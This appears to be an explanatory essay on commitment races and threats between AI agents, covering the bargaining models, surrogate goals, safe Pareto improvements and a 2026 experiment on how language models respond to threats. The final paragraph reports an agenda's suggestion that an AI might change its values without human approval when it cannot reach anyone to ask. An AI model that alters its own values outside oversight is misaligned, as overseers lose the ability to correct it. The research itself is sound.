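Kokotajlo's example of a disastrous commitment involves two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Both solutions are respectable theories of fair division, but when the AIs meet years later, they go to war.

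Suppose A and B have 12 units of land to divide. A can use all of it, but B can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives each side 6, because that maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 8 and B 4, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If A believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B believes in the Nash solution, A claims 8 and B claims 6. Their claims total 14 units, and their dispute over the extra 2 may destroy all the land.

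The war comes about in stages.

1. A believes that nearly everyone it might meet will accept 8 as its fair share, or at least give way.
2. From this belief, A fixes a policy of demanding 8 and punishing anyone who resists.
3. B expects agents like A to give way to a resolute opponent, so it fixes a policy of demanding 6 and punishing anyone who claims more than that. This is a good response to an A that gives way, but no such A exists.
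4. They meet, each sees the other as a bully, and both carry out their punishments. Each now knows that its belief was wrong, but it chose its policy precisely so that such knowledge would make no difference.

The original mistake can also harm agents whose own beliefs are all correct. Suppose C plays the game of Chicken above and correctly predicts that many of its opponents will commit. If it yields to them, it gets 2 each time. It could instead never yield, hoping that opponents will notice this policy and settle for 5 each. If 85% of them notice, the policy is worth about 2.8 per game, so C should adopt it. (It breaks even at 80%.) But C then crashes into the remaining 15%, whose mistaken beliefs led them to commit without knowing that C existed.

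Kokotajlo has since become more optimistic, though he still treats the problem as a priority. In a later discussion he argued that aggressive commitments benefit an agent only if the other agents are mostly consequentialists. Real agents, including AIs, will probably have learned or evolved defences against exploitation, and a bully who meets many such agents will waste resources fighting them. In the game of Chicken, aggression stops being worthwhile once more than one opponent in five has such a defence. But this deters a bully only if he believes it, and an agent that commits early has had little time to find out.

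### Disagreement without mistakes

Economists have studied a similar problem in which nobody is mistaken. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Vincent Crawford modeled two rational parties who commit to demands without knowing how much backing down will hurt them. A politician who promises voters a certain deal, for example, doesn't know how angry they will be if he accepts less.

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) restates the model with one small change. Two players dividing a sum of 1 announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands total 1 or less, each player gets its demand plus half of anything left over. If they total more than 1, each player privately learns what it would lose by backing down. With probability *q* this is more than the whole sum, so the player is stuck with its demand. Otherwise backing down is free. Each player then sticks or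 concedes. If only one concedes, it gets what the other's demand leaves. If both concede, each gets what the other's demand leaves, and they share the rest. If both stick, they get nothing.

Suppose *q* is 20%. A plan for each player to demand half is then unstable. A player who demands just under two-thirds can expect the other to concede whenever the other is free to, because sticking would risk getting nothing. If the greedy player is free, it can concede too and lose little. It gets about 0.56 on average, which is more than the half it would get under the plan.

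In one equilibrium, each player demands 0.6 and concedes if it can. They fail to agree only when both are stuck, which happens 4% of the time. Each player receives 0.48 on average. Dutta proves that for any *q* between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which disagreement has probability *q*². When *q* is below one-half, every equilibrium has some risk of disagreement. Both players know the odds and choose well, so correcting their beliefs would not help.

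Wrong beliefs make the outcome much worse. If both players believe that *q*, the chance that a player is stuck with its demand, is 20% when it is really 60%, they make the same demands as if it were 20%. They then fail to agree 36% of the time, and each averages 0.32 instead of the 0.48 it expected. An updateless agent resembles a player who is almost certain to be stuck, and two such agents who underestimate each other's firmness will usually get nothing.

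The results depend a good deal on how commitments work. In a model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, making a commitment lowers a player's payoff only slightly, and each commitment succeeds with a fixed probability *q*, whatever the player has demanded. Once bad strategies are eliminated, the only remaining outcome is that both players demand everything and conflict occurs with probability *q*². Conflict therefore becomes nearly certain as *q* approaches 1.

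Dutta gets a more hopeful result by assuming that the penalty for backing down can take any value in a range, and that both players observe the penalties almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A greedier demand leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding, so the opponent is more likely to hold to their own demand, which discourages greed. If both players face the same uncertain penalty, they always agree. If their penalties are independent and tend to be high enough, they also avoid disagreement, and an equal split is an equilibrium.

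Weak commitments are less dangerous too. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both players' power to commit shrinks to nothing, every equilibrium approaches a generalized version of the Nash solution. Dutta's later *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* presents a model in which bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. These results are encouraging for politicians and trade unions, but less so for agents that never back down and have never met.

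### Learning and the prior

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the theory of updateless agents, argued in 2024 that the problem has no general solution. He thinks an agent has to trade off the benefits of learning against the strategic benefits of not letting what it learns affect its actions.

He illustrates this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the predictor uses a digit of pi, say the trillionth, instead of a coin. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if it is even, rewards agents that would have paid. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit thinks both cases are equally likely and wants to be one that would pay. An agent that has worked it out, and acts on the result, keeps its money when the digit is odd, so the predictor would not have rewarded it had the digit been even. Knowing the digit could still be useful for other purposes.

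Chicken involves the same tradeoff, since adapting to the opponent prevents a crash but invites aggression. Soto points out that an agent can learn about its opponent without watching it. Just thinking about the game's basic incentives reveals something about what the opponent will probably do, and the agent may later wish it hadn't thought about them. An agent that anticipates this may commit after a few seconds' thought, while its beliefs are still crude. Demski has described two updateless agents in this position as racing to make the most uninformed decision.

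Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness, as he understood it, did not mean refusing to learn or being terrified of information. An updateless agent can learn anything, because it responds to each new fact in the way its earlier self would have wanted. It would have reason to stay ignorant only if another agent punished it for knowing things, and that agent should end up worse off for doing so.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can safely learn things, and said he had exaggerated to illustrate his point. The problem he raises is that the agent has to decide from its prior which facts it will allow to change its actions, and no rule gives the right answer for every prior.

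Yudkowsky's correction is right but doesn't remove the danger. An updateless driver who puts *k* at 10% might adopt a policy of driving straight whatever happens. Seeing the other driver throw his steering wheel out of the window wouldn't weaken her policy, so the information wouldn't harm her. But it wouldn't help her either, and she would crash. With a prior of 30%, she would have adopted a policy of looking and yielding, and would have survived. Both policies are updateless and differ only in the prior, and the updateless rule doesn't determine which prior is better.

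Soto argues that an agent can't escape the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on what the agent had learned, and an opponent could exploit this. If the decision didn't depend on what the agent had learned, the agent would be updateless again.

One participant proposed a compromise in which an agent updates on its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, but it does worse in cases like the one with pi. Soto doubted that calculations and observations can be cleanly separated. He also thought that an agent following this rule would still meet others who had gained an advantage by ignoring their calculations. Another compromise, which Demski has explored, has a small, slow-learning part of the agent choose policies for the rest. The agent then sticks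 to a policy for a long time but not forever, so an opponent who can outlast the slow part may still gain by holding out.

Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could choose what to think about first. It could study bargaining in general, and put off thinking about what particular opponents might do until it has found a strategy with good properties. This is sensible advice for an agent that recognizes the danger early enough, but the agent still has to guess which thoughts are safe before it has had them.

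The title of an April 2025 LessWrong post describes commitment races as a technical problem that a superintelligence can easily solve. Soto had already given a reason to doubt this. Some tasks, such as beating a human at Go, stay equally hard as a player improves, so a good enough player will manage them. Beating a copy of oneself doesn't get easier with skill, because the copy improves too, and he thinks bargaining is more like that. Smarter agents get better at cooperating, but also at getting a little more than their share. Soto accepts that cooperation could improve faster than trickery, but he put the chance that superintelligences would coordinate easily from the start at below 50%.

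### Changing a policy for the right reasons

The agents so far knew what could happen but misjudged the odds. An agent can also fail to think of a possibility, like someone who plays a board game without knowing one of its rules. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers a possibility it had missed.

Their example is a game of Chicken between a driver, Alice, and a predictor. Alice's payoffs are the Countess's divided by ten, so the example applies directly to the Countess. Suppose the Countess has never imagined an unresponsive Baron. She assumes that all Barons predict her perfectly and care about the result, so she adopts a policy of refusing and expects no threats. Then a demand arrives, which her assumptions rule out, and it occurs to her for the first time that a Baron could be unresponsive.

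If she is *closed-minded*, she ignores the discovery, refuses, and loses 100. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what credence she should have given unresponsive Barons at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that looks best from that revised prior. She does not treat the demand as evidence about which Baron she faces. She still refuses if she decides on 5%, which is below her limit of 10%, but pays if she decides on 50%.

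A calculating Baron may exploit this. If he predicts that his demand will make the Countess think of unresponsive Barons and then settle on 50%, he makes the demand and collects his 10 units. He would have left a closed-minded Countess alone. Macé and colleagues therefore also define a stricter version, in which the agent keeps its old policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit the agent this way. But the stricter Countess also refuses the Barons who really are unresponsive, and loses 100 to each of them.

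Macé and colleagues show that no version can always both avoid exploitation and follow the best policy by the revised prior. They prefer to follow the revised prior and accept some exploitation. Whether this helps the Countess depends on how accurate the revised prior is. If she puts the share of unresponsive Barons at 50% when it is actually below 10%, she pays when she should refuse, and she would have done better never to think of unresponsive Barons at all.

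It is hard to say where the revised prior should come from. Under reverse Bayesianism, a popular principle, an agent preserves the relative odds of the possibilities it already knew about. If the Countess thought traders were twice as common as blackmailers, she should go on thinking so. Some philosophers object that a new possibility can affect the relative odds of the old ones. The principle also doesn't determine how much credence she should give the new possibility, which is the number she needs. A Baron could try to influence that number by telling her alarming stories about unresponsive Barons, and she would have to judge the stories without relying on his word.

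An open-minded agent may also want to close its mind. Macé and colleagues mention that open-mindedness may take more computing, that the agent may not trust its later beliefs, and that others may respond better to a fixed policy because it is easier to predict. The last reason restarts the race to commit, since an agent that closes its mind to become predictable has to do so before it knows what it has overlooked.

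Open-mindedness helps with honest oversights. If A claimed 8 units of land because it had never heard of the Nash solution, it can revise its policy when it meets B. If both adopt each other's theory, A claims 6 and B claims 4, which leaves 2 units unclaimed. But as DiGiovanni points out, open-mindedness doesn't help agents who ignored each other's demands on purpose. For example, A may have known about the Nash solution and expected B to yield anyway.

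### Apologies

One reader of Kokotajlo's post thought that an agent could safely commit early if it was willing to admit mistakes. It would resist bullying, as best it could currently define it, but make an exception for considerations it honestly hadn't thought of. If it realized its mistake in time, it would ask for clarification before punishing anyone. If it realized too late, it would apologize, pay compensation, and sacrifice something to prove that the mistake was real. In return, the other side would stop retaliating.

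This might work well between agents who can communicate. Suppose A and B both commit in the game of Chicken, and each loses 1 unit a day in a conflict that would last ten days. After three days, A realizes that it was wrong and yields. If B accepts, A gets 2 but has already lost 3, so it ends with −1 instead of −10. B gets 8 and has also lost 3, so it ends with 5, the same as if both had yielded from the start. B therefore has little reason to object, though it may still ask for compensation.

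The apology can work only if B's policy allows B to accept it. If B has committed to punishing A for the full ten days whatever A does, the apology achieves nothing. Kokotajlo worries that AIs could easily bind themselves to such unforgiving policies.

Easy apologies also encourage reckless commitments. Suppose that an agent can withdraw before a collision does any damage, by yielding and paying compensation of *K*, and that the other side never withdraws. Committing is then worth 8(1 − *k*) + (2 − *K*)*k*. This is better than waiting if

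*k* < 3 / (3 + *K*).

| Compensation for a mistaken commitment | Committing first looks better if the other's chance of committing is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 12 | 20% |

If apologizing carries no penalty, every agent should commit and then apologize when it goes wrong. Compensation of 12 leaves the agent with −10, the same as if it had fought, so it deters just as much as the fight would have. Deterring an agent that puts *k* at only 10% would take compensation of at least 27. A smaller payment can still end a conflict that has begun, but it makes others somewhat more willing to risk starting one.

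In acausal bargaining, the parties can't send each other messages, so a late apology may never reach the other side. The same reader imagined an agent that simulates its counterpart for only 100 steps. If the counterpart sees its mistake at step 101, the simulation has already ended, and the agent has chosen its response to a counterpart that wasn't sorry. The reader also imagined a car dealer who withdraws his offer if the buyer thinks for more than ten steps, which limits the buyer to choices worked out in advance. Another participant noted that human salespeople already do this.

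The natural remedy is to include the apology in the policy from the start and make it simple enough for a short simulation to find. The other side will then know that the agent gives way when it discovers an honest mistake, but also that the commitment is less firm than it looks. It may therefore try to produce the conditions for an apology, just as a calculating Baron might try to make the Countess think of unresponsive Barons. If the agent hides the apology beyond step 100, its commitment looks as firm as ever, but the other side can't see that the agent would correct its mistake.

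Even when both sides can see that they were wrong, they still have to settle who will withdraw. This puts them back in a game of Chicken, where the side that withdraws gets 2 and the other gets 8, so each would rather wait for the other to withdraw.

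## Reducing the damage when a mistaken threat is carried out

An apology comes after the damage has begun. Agents that could inspect each other's secrets and decision procedures might avoid the mistake, because neither would have to guess what the other would do. Without that access, they may still be able to arrange in advance for a mistaken threat to do less damage if it is carried out.

### Disclosure with conditions

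The Countess mistook the Baron's fair warning for blackmail because she hadn't heard about the newspaper's offer for her letters. He could have shown her the offer. But suppose it names the editor, and her brother the Archduke would confront the editor with a pistol. The Baron would then want to show her the offer only if she had bound herself to use it solely to decide whether to pay.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can make such arrangements. Each agent submits a commitment device, such as a program, that responds to the other agents' devices. The device determines how the agent acts and which other agents learn its private information. An agent can keep this information secret but can't lie about it.

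Their example is a war over territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. A weak army would win 20% of the time and a strong one 60%. The winner takes everything, but each side loses a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. Country 2 can therefore expect 0.1 of the value from war if its army is weak and 0.5 if it is strong. If country 1 thinks there is only a 20% chance that the army is strong, it does best to offer 0.1 and risk a war. When the army is strong, country 2 refuses, and the war destroys a fifth of the territory's value.

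A strong country 2 could let in inspectors to prove its strength. In many models of this kind, the possibility of proof is enough for everyone's strength to become known, because the strong reveal theirs and everyone takes silence as a sign of weakness. But here the inspectors would also discover a weak point in country 2's defences, which country 1 could then attack. Country 1 wouldn't risk that attack without knowing where the weak point was. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

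Conditional devices let country 2 admit the inspectors on the condition that country 1's device does not exploit the weak point and offers, say, 0.6 to a strong army. Country 2 then gets 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expected from war, and country 1 gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices like these can support any efficient outcome in equilibrium, provided that each agent expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. If one agent submits a different device, the others punish it and share information only with each other.

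This result shows what agents can achieve if they already expect the right devices from one another. In the basic version, a device punishes any device that doesn't match the plan exactly, even one that would have made the same decisions. Two agents with different plans for a fair peace would therefore punish each other, even if both were honest about their armies. Incompatible commitments can thus cause punishment even after disclosure has corrected mistakes about private facts.

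DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a more flexible version, in which programs simulate one another and cooperate with any program that discloses and cooperates in return. To keep the simulations from going on forever, each program has a small probability *ε* of cooperating without checking. This makes it slightly exploitable. If *ε* is 1%, an agent that submits a different program can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

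The agents must also be able to trust what they read, since the Baron might show the Countess one program and act on another. Showing a program may also reveal the secrets it is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from private information, or putting copies of the agents in a sealed box. The copies would inspect each other and report only the agreed results, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to leak anything else. Neither solution helps if the agents cannot interpret each other's programs, which is a real danger when different developers train neural networks separately. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and the resulting commitments incompatible.

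A Countess who refuses every threat would want to show the stranger her program, because he threatens her only on the 2% chance he thinks there is that she will pay, and reading the program would reduce that chance to zero. A Countess who pays would prefer to hide hers. If the stranger knows that every target could show him a program, he can treat those who don't as payers. But if some refusers have no program he can read, he will mistake them for payers.

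### The Countess and the vase

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Tobias Baumann suggested that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to its existing ones, as a honeypot for threats. This "surrogate goal" changes what a mistaken threat destroys when it is carried out, without correcting the threatener's mistake. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky later arrived at something similar independently.

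Suppose the Baron owns an ugly vase. The Countess considers it worthless, but he could sell it for 99 units. She starts to treat smashing the vase as a loss of 101, slightly worse than the disclosure of her letters. The Baron can now threaten to smash it unless she pays him 10. He makes this threat instead of threatening to disclose the letters because she is at least as likely to pay, and he loses 99 instead of 100 if she refuses.

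If he wrongly predicted that she would pay, she refuses and he smashes his vase. Her letters are still secret, so she has lost nothing she originally valued. The table shows her average loss from a mistaken threat, measured by her original values.

| The Countess's policy | The Baron threatens the letters | The Baron threatens the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 100 | 0 |
| Pay 90% of the time | 19 | 9 |
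| Always pay | 10 | 10 |

The vase helps a strict refuser most, because mistaken threats hurt her most. It doesn't help someone who always pays, since the Baron still gets his money. A surrogate goal isn't meant to make the target harder to coerce.

This works only if the Baron is right that the Countess treats the two threats alike, though he can be wrong about whether she will pay. He might be bad at predicting whether a particular Countess will give in but still know, from her program or from how she raised her steward, that the vase matters to her as much as the letters. If he suspects that her interest in the vase is a trick, he will threaten the letters and she gains nothing. The vase also doesn't protect her from a Baron who wants to hurt her, or from one who would publish the letters for profit.

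The Countess must also go on conceding as often as before, which is hard because once the Baron has threatened the vase, she can refuse him and lose nothing by her original values. If she refuses for that reason, later Barons will see that threatening the vase doesn't work and go back to using the letters. One solution is for her to really care about the vase, but then she will be miserable when he smashes it. She could instead send a steward who cares about the vase to bargain on her behalf.

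An updateless Countess doesn't have to care about the vase. She can adopt a policy of answering threats to the vase exactly as she would threats to the letters, and keep to that policy when the Baron arrives with a hammer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda calls this concession equivalence and notes that an agent can achieve it without broadly changing its preferences.

Finally, the Baron will threaten the vase instead of the letters only if he is no worse off doing so. But if smashing the vase hurts him much less than disclosing the letters would, the Countess will attract threats that he would not otherwise have made. Suppose she pays 80% of the time. Threatening the letters then loses him 12 units on average, so he stays silent. If smashing the vase would lose him only 20 units, threatening it gains him 4 on average, and she loses 8.

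She may not know what the vase is worth to the Baron. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann lists this kind of private information as one of two key obstacles. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models a threatener who knows better than the target how much each threat would harm him through lost reputation or the reactions of third parties. If she overestimates the vase's worth to the Baron, she invites extra threats, but if she underestimates it because she doesn't know it was a present from his mother, he threatens the letters after all.

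The stranger would need a much cheaper vase, since he loses only 0.1 by disclosing the letters. Money is a more general surrogate. The Countess could treat a threat to burn some amount of money like a threat to spend the same amount on harming her. The Baron would then have to threaten to burn about 100 units, and the stranger only 0.1.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested money-burning as a surrogate goal in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with two versions of each threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In one version it threatens to spend a sum of money on spreading damaging rumours about him, and in the other it threatens to burn the same sum of its own money. The aim was for a model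 to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The researchers measured this by sampling 20 answers per scenario.

They compared four methods.

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning gave the model further training on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step method asked a model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then had it respond to the rewritten version.
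- A variant of the three-step method used a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

The three-step method ran each step in a separate conversation. The model that decided whether to pay saw only an ordinary threat, so it couldn't refuse on the grounds that burning money would do no real harm. This removes the temptation that the Countess faces when the Baron threatens the vase.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method was close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, since a model that gave too much weight to burning money might waste effort preventing it. In these scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The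 simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10% when they didn't.

These are encouraging results about a narrow question. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all old by 2026, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite many of the threats, so it gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Some models were inclined never to give in, which would have made equal treatment trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions to get behaviour worth comparing.

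The experiments also had no live threatener, so they tested whether a model would treat the two threats alike, but not whether a threatener would believe this and switch to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. They also point out that the right response is harder to define when the target can do more than pay or refuse. For example, a restaurant owner might answer the rumours with an advertising campaign, but the equivalent response to burning money is unclear.

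### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained before. In their model, people hand a game over to delegates and can't assign even probabilities to how the delegates will play it. The people look for new instructions that will make nobody worse off, whatever the delegates do.

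Having the Baron threaten the vase instead of the letters is approximately an improvement of this kind. The Countess loses no more than before, and the Baron does at least as well, whether she always refuses, always pays or does something in between. By contrast, a new policy of refusing every threat would make him worse off if she used to pay.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give another example. Two parties who would otherwise fight over territory hold a lottery for it, in which each has the same chance of winning as it would have had in a war. The stronger side keeps its advantage, and the parties don't have to lower their demands or agree on whose claim is fair.

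But a policy can improve on another without being the best one available. The Countess does better paying 90% of the time with the vase than without it, but against Barons who predict her perfectly she loses nothing by always refusing, so the comparison doesn't show that she should pay 90% of the time. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. They make everyone better off than under some default, but we still need a reason to start from that default.

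### Renegotiation between programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues look for improvements that work from any starting point. They assume that the agents have probabilistic beliefs about each other, which may be wrong. Each agent submits the program it expects to do best, and each program can read the other.

In their example, two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting, and there are three possible times.

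| Time | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Each person thinks the other's program will probably demand its owner's favourite slot but give way to a program that never yields, so each submits one that never yields. The programs insist on different slots, the meeting doesn't happen, and both people get nothing, even though each program was a good choice given what its owner believed.

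A renegotiation program adds a second stage.

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its original policy.
2. If both renegotiate, it works out what would happen if each followed its original policy.
3. If the result would be wasteful, each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both.
4. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome. Otherwise, they follow their original policies.

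Here both programs could propose slot 3 whenever their demands conflict, which would give each person 1 instead of 0. Neither person has to concede the argument over slots 1 and 2 beforehand.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each agent should be willing to renegotiate as long as it is certain that the other won't punish it for doing so. If the other agent doesn't renegotiate, or makes a different proposal, the result is the same as before. If the proposals match, neither agent is worse off.

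Getting the two proposals to match is difficult. If the first assistant proposes slot 1 and the second proposes slot 2, they have repeated their original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a *set* of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The agents still have to use the same rule, but this is like agreeing on a programming language, since neither gains from one rule over another.

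With sets like these, each agent can guarantee itself at least the worst payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. That payoff is 1 in the meeting example and 2 in the game of Chicken from the discussion of commitment races. In that game, both drivers get 5 if they both yield and −10 if they crash, and if only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 8. An agent that commits because it wrongly expects the other to yield therefore does no worse than if it had yielded.

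To give both drivers 2, the programs could use a shared lottery in which both yield four times out of five and crash the fifth time. The lottery includes crashes because if one program offered to fall back on 5 each, the other could safely reject everything less favourable to itself, including the outcome in which it yields and gets 2. A fallback of 2 gives it no reason to reject that outcome, since it would get 2 either way. Like Yudkowsky's responder, who sometimes rejects an unfair offer, the agent accepts some waste so that the other side doesn't gain from being greedy.

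The guarantee holds even if the agents have wrong and conflicting beliefs about who will yield, but not if they are wrong about whether opponents will punish them for renegotiating. Suppose an agent commits, expecting nine opponents in ten to yield, for a payoff of 8, and the tenth to crash into it, for a payoff of −10. If renegotiation raises the crash payoff to 2, the agent gains 1.2 on average. But some opponents who would have yielded may hold out once they see that the agent renegotiates, and each of them reduces its payoff from 8 to 2. If more than about 22% of the opponents who would have yielded hold out, the agent would have done better not to renegotiate.

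The results also assume that the agents can read each other's programs exactly, know each other's payoffs and submit their programs simultaneously. The guarantee is only a minimum, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents with unlucky beliefs may never get more than that, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

### When safety encourages bigger demands

An improvement is safe only relative to the policies the agents started with, and agents may start with different policies if they know that renegotiation will protect them. In Chicken, suppose each agent thinks there is a 30% chance the other will commit. Without renegotiation, committing is worth 2.6 and waiting is worth 4.1, so both wait and get 5. If renegotiation raises each agent's payoff from a collision, where both commit, from −10 to 2, committing is worth 6.2, so both commit and get 2.

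The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. An agent that foresees it may refuse to take part in an improvement unless the other side keeps its demands unchanged. The agenda describes two ways to make this condition precise. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

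Suppose each agent in the example commits whether or not the other renegotiates. Their demands satisfy participation independence. But the agents commit only because they expect to renegotiate, and would have waited if they had known the other side wouldn't renegotiate. This violates foreknowledge independence and leaves both worse off. The agenda leaves open whether agents need the stricter condition. In this example they clearly do, at least if the aim is to do better than they would have in a world without renegotiation.

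The same problem makes the order of the Countess's decisions matter. If she decides how often to pay after arranging for the Baron to threaten the vase, and still doesn't care about the vase, she will choose to refuse every time. The Baron then has no reason to prefer threatening the vase. If she first appoints a steward who cares about the vase and lets him decide how often to pay, a smashed vase would hurt him as much as disclosure would have hurt her. The agenda therefore suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

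### What remains unsettled in 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists safe Pareto improvements as one of the group's two lines of research. According to its agenda, advanced AIs will probably use them without being told to, but this isn't likely enough to make work on the problem unnecessary.

Some remaining difficulties are theoretical. The published results assume that agents commit simultaneously, but a real agent may be able to influence others by announcing its commitment first. Unpublished work by the group suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but the researchers haven't fully checked it. The assumption about punishment is also doubtful, because agents may respond to crude facts about one another, such as whether an opponent renegotiates at all. The set-based program from 2024 needs repair because it offers its fallback outcome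 to any opponent willing to use the same kind of program, however aggressively that opponent bargains. The opponent therefore has little to lose by demanding more.

Renegotiation programs are also hard to verify. To trust one, the other side must know what the program would have demanded from someone who refused to renegotiate. The other side can't observe this, so it has to work it out from the code. A surrogate goal may be easier to verify, since the other side might only need to confirm that the agent has the new goal and controls the bargaining.

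An agent can also rule out these remedies before it has thought of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts a resolution to follow UDT as a commitment. If the Countess becomes updateless before she has heard of surrogate goals, her policy may be to ignore any threat against a vase, and if she is closed-minded she will never revise it. Developers could make a similar mistake when designing an AI. The agenda gives the example of a rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misbehaviour, but if a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests allowing the AI to adopt one without approval when it can't reach anyone to ask.
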